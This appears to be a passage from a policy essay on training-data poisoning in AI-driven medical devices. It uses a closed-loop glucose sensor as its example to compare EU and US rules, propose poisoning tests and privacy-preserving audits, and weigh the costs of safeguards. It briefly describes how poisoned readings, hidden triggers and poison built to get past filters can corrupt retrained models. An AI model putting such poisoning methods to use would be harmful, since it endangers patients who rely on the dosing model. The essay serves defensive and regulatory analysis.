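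However, the guidance defines data integrity largely as evidence that nobody has changed the data unexpectedly. A falsely low glucose reading would meet this definition if it stayed the same from sensor to database. The guidance tells developers to look for inaccurate material "as much as possible" but gives no method for doing so with sensor data.

The guidance advises against storing suspicious data at all, which could cause problems because investigators need the original readings after an incident, and a suspicious record may belong to an unusual patient. Quarantining such readings would preserve them while keeping them out of reach of training programs.

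In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers systems that control physical equipment. It advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to plan for safe operation when the AI fails. This is good advice for a water plant because it doesn't depend on detecting a false reading. Like the May guidance, the document creates no legal duty.

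### One glucose sensor under two sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a glucose sensor that people wear for 14 days. The sensor sends readings to a phone, where a learned model sets the insulin dose. The company stores the readings and retrains the model every month. The EU puts closed-loop systems like this in its highest class of medical device, so an outside body must assess the product and the model counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

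| Part of the system | EU | United States | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Medical Device Regulation: accuracy and immunity to interference | Accuracy limits for glucose monitors that feed automated pumps | A signal designed to exploit that particular sensor |
| Data link | Medical Device Regulation: protection from unauthorised access | Section 524B, plus a strategy for secure transmission | A reading that was false before transmission |
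| Training data | AI Act, Articles 10 and 15, from 2 August 2028 | FDA review with non-binding guidance | A required poisoning test with a pass mark |
| Retraining | AI Act: control of feedback loops | An approved change plan, or a new application for significant changes | A required test of each new version against poisoned data |

The US accuracy rule sets the strictest requirement for the readings themselves. In the clinical study for a glucose monitor, no reading may be below 70 mg/dL when blood glucose is above 180, or above 180 when blood glucose is below 70. The Californian lawsuit alleges a reading of 68 when the true value was 551, which would have failed this test. But the study takes place before the product goes on sale, so it can't reveal a fault that begins later on one production line. The maker has to find such a fault through quality control and complaints.

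The safeguards are weakest when models are retrained. Suppose a defective batch of glucose sensors reads 20% low for two months, and the company's change plan requires each new model to forecast glucose within a set error. A model retrained on those readings passes a test that uses the same sensors, because the test readings are also low. It would fail a test against blood samples from a group of users, but neither set of rules explicitly requires that test for every retraining.

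Under the EU AI Act, changes that the maker planned in advance and the assessor saw in the original application don't count as a substantial modification. This is reasonable, since monthly retraining would be impractical if every update needed a full assessment. But a weakness in the original plan then carries over to every later version.

The company could test this product for poisoning by replacing one user's readings with false ones, retraining the model, and measuring how much the doses change for everyone else. It could then repeat the test with a whole production batch and with a hidden trigger. The AI Act already requires makers to test high-risk systems against measures defined in advance, so an assessor could ask for these results without a new law.

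A fair objection to making one test compulsory is that makers would design their models to pass it and attackers would choose a different attack, much as Koh and colleagues designed poison to get past known filters. A fixed test would still catch models that a single faulty sensor can change, even if it didn't resemble the cleverest attack.

### Does privacy law hinder detection?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law can unintentionally protect an attacker. In their example, 200 to 500 people visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and give false medical histories, which later become training data. Each visit looks ordinary, so the pattern appears only when someone compares patients. The US health privacy rules (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restrict such comparisons. The researchers know of no precedent for this scenario and have low confidence in it.

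The same difficulty would arise with sensors. A falsely low reading in one patient could have many causes, but several among patients whose sensors share a batch or gateway would help narrow down the cause. According to Abtahi and colleagues, most hospitals avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

But the law permits more than this caution suggests. HIPAA lets hospitals give patient information to a device's maker to report defects or support a recall. The GDPR allows the use of health data to keep medical devices safe, where EU or national law provides for it. Abtahi and colleagues conclude that the hurdles are operational, not insurmountable legal barriers, which is a much weaker claim than the "paradox" they describe earlier.

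An audit can also work without pooling records. Suppose 20 hospitals each have ten patients who use sensors from the same batch, and 5% of good sensors disagree with a blood test. Each hospital finds one or two disagreements, which is unremarkable, since two or more would occur by chance about 9% of the time. If the hospitals share only their counts, the total is 30 out of 200, when about ten would be expected. Good sensors would have less than a one in a million chance of producing that total. The hospitals could add a little random noise to the total to hide whether any one patient was in it, and the excess of 20 would still be clear.

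This audit would find a bad batch but not an attack on one patient, because one false sensor would barely change the total. It would also fail if hospitals didn't record the batch number or take blood tests.

Some privacy techniques make poisoning harder to detect. For federated learning, the NSA recommends secure multi-party computation, in which participants calculate a joint result without revealing their own contributions. In the earlier example, where 99 devices sent +0.01 and one sent −2, the server would receive only the sum, −1.01, which doesn't show that one device caused it. The participants could calculate a median under the same protection, but that would take more computation.

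The July 2026 changes to the AI Act let developers use sensitive personal data, including health data, to detect and correct bias when no other data will do. A developer could use such data to check whether a filter removes too many patients from a minority group. But the developer can't share the data with other parties and has to delete them once the bias is corrected, so the changes offer little help to hospitals that want to search for poisoning together.

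### What do the safeguards cost?

Device makers object that security raises prices and shortens battery life. The battery objection is weak for a glucose sensor. At the rate given earlier, signing every reading for 14 days would use about 29 joules, or roughly 1.2% of the energy in a typical coin cell.

Security updates can use a lot of energy for a small sensor that has to receive them for ten years. Suppose each update keeps the radio on for five minutes at 0.2 watts, which takes 60 joules. Monthly updates would use 7,200 joules over the ten years, enough to drain about three coin cells. In a gas detector with a large lithium battery that holds 250,000 joules, the same updates would use about 3% of the charge. GSMA notes that devices on cellular networks need remote updates and security for years. Makers therefore have to allow for this energy when they choose the battery.

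If a secure chip adds 50 cents to the cost of each disposable sensor, 3 million sensors cost an extra $1.5 million. A patient who uses 26 sensors a year would pay $13 more if the maker passed on the whole cost. That seems modest beside the price of the sensors, but a health service with a fixed budget might still choose the cheaper product.

Makers also complain about overlapping rules, and the European Union partly agrees. It has acknowledged that late standards made compliance harder than expected, and it lets smaller companies submit simpler documentation. Simpler forms are unlikely to make a glucose model less safe, as long as the company must still show where its training data came from.

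The most useful safeguard is an independent measurement, but persuading users to take one may be harder than paying for it. If 1,000 users of a company's glucose sensors each did one extra finger-prick test a week, the company would have 52,000 blood values a year to compare with its sensor readings. At 50 cents a test strip, that would cost $26,000. But many people wear a glucose sensor so that they can stop pricking their fingers, and the company would have to persuade them to start again.
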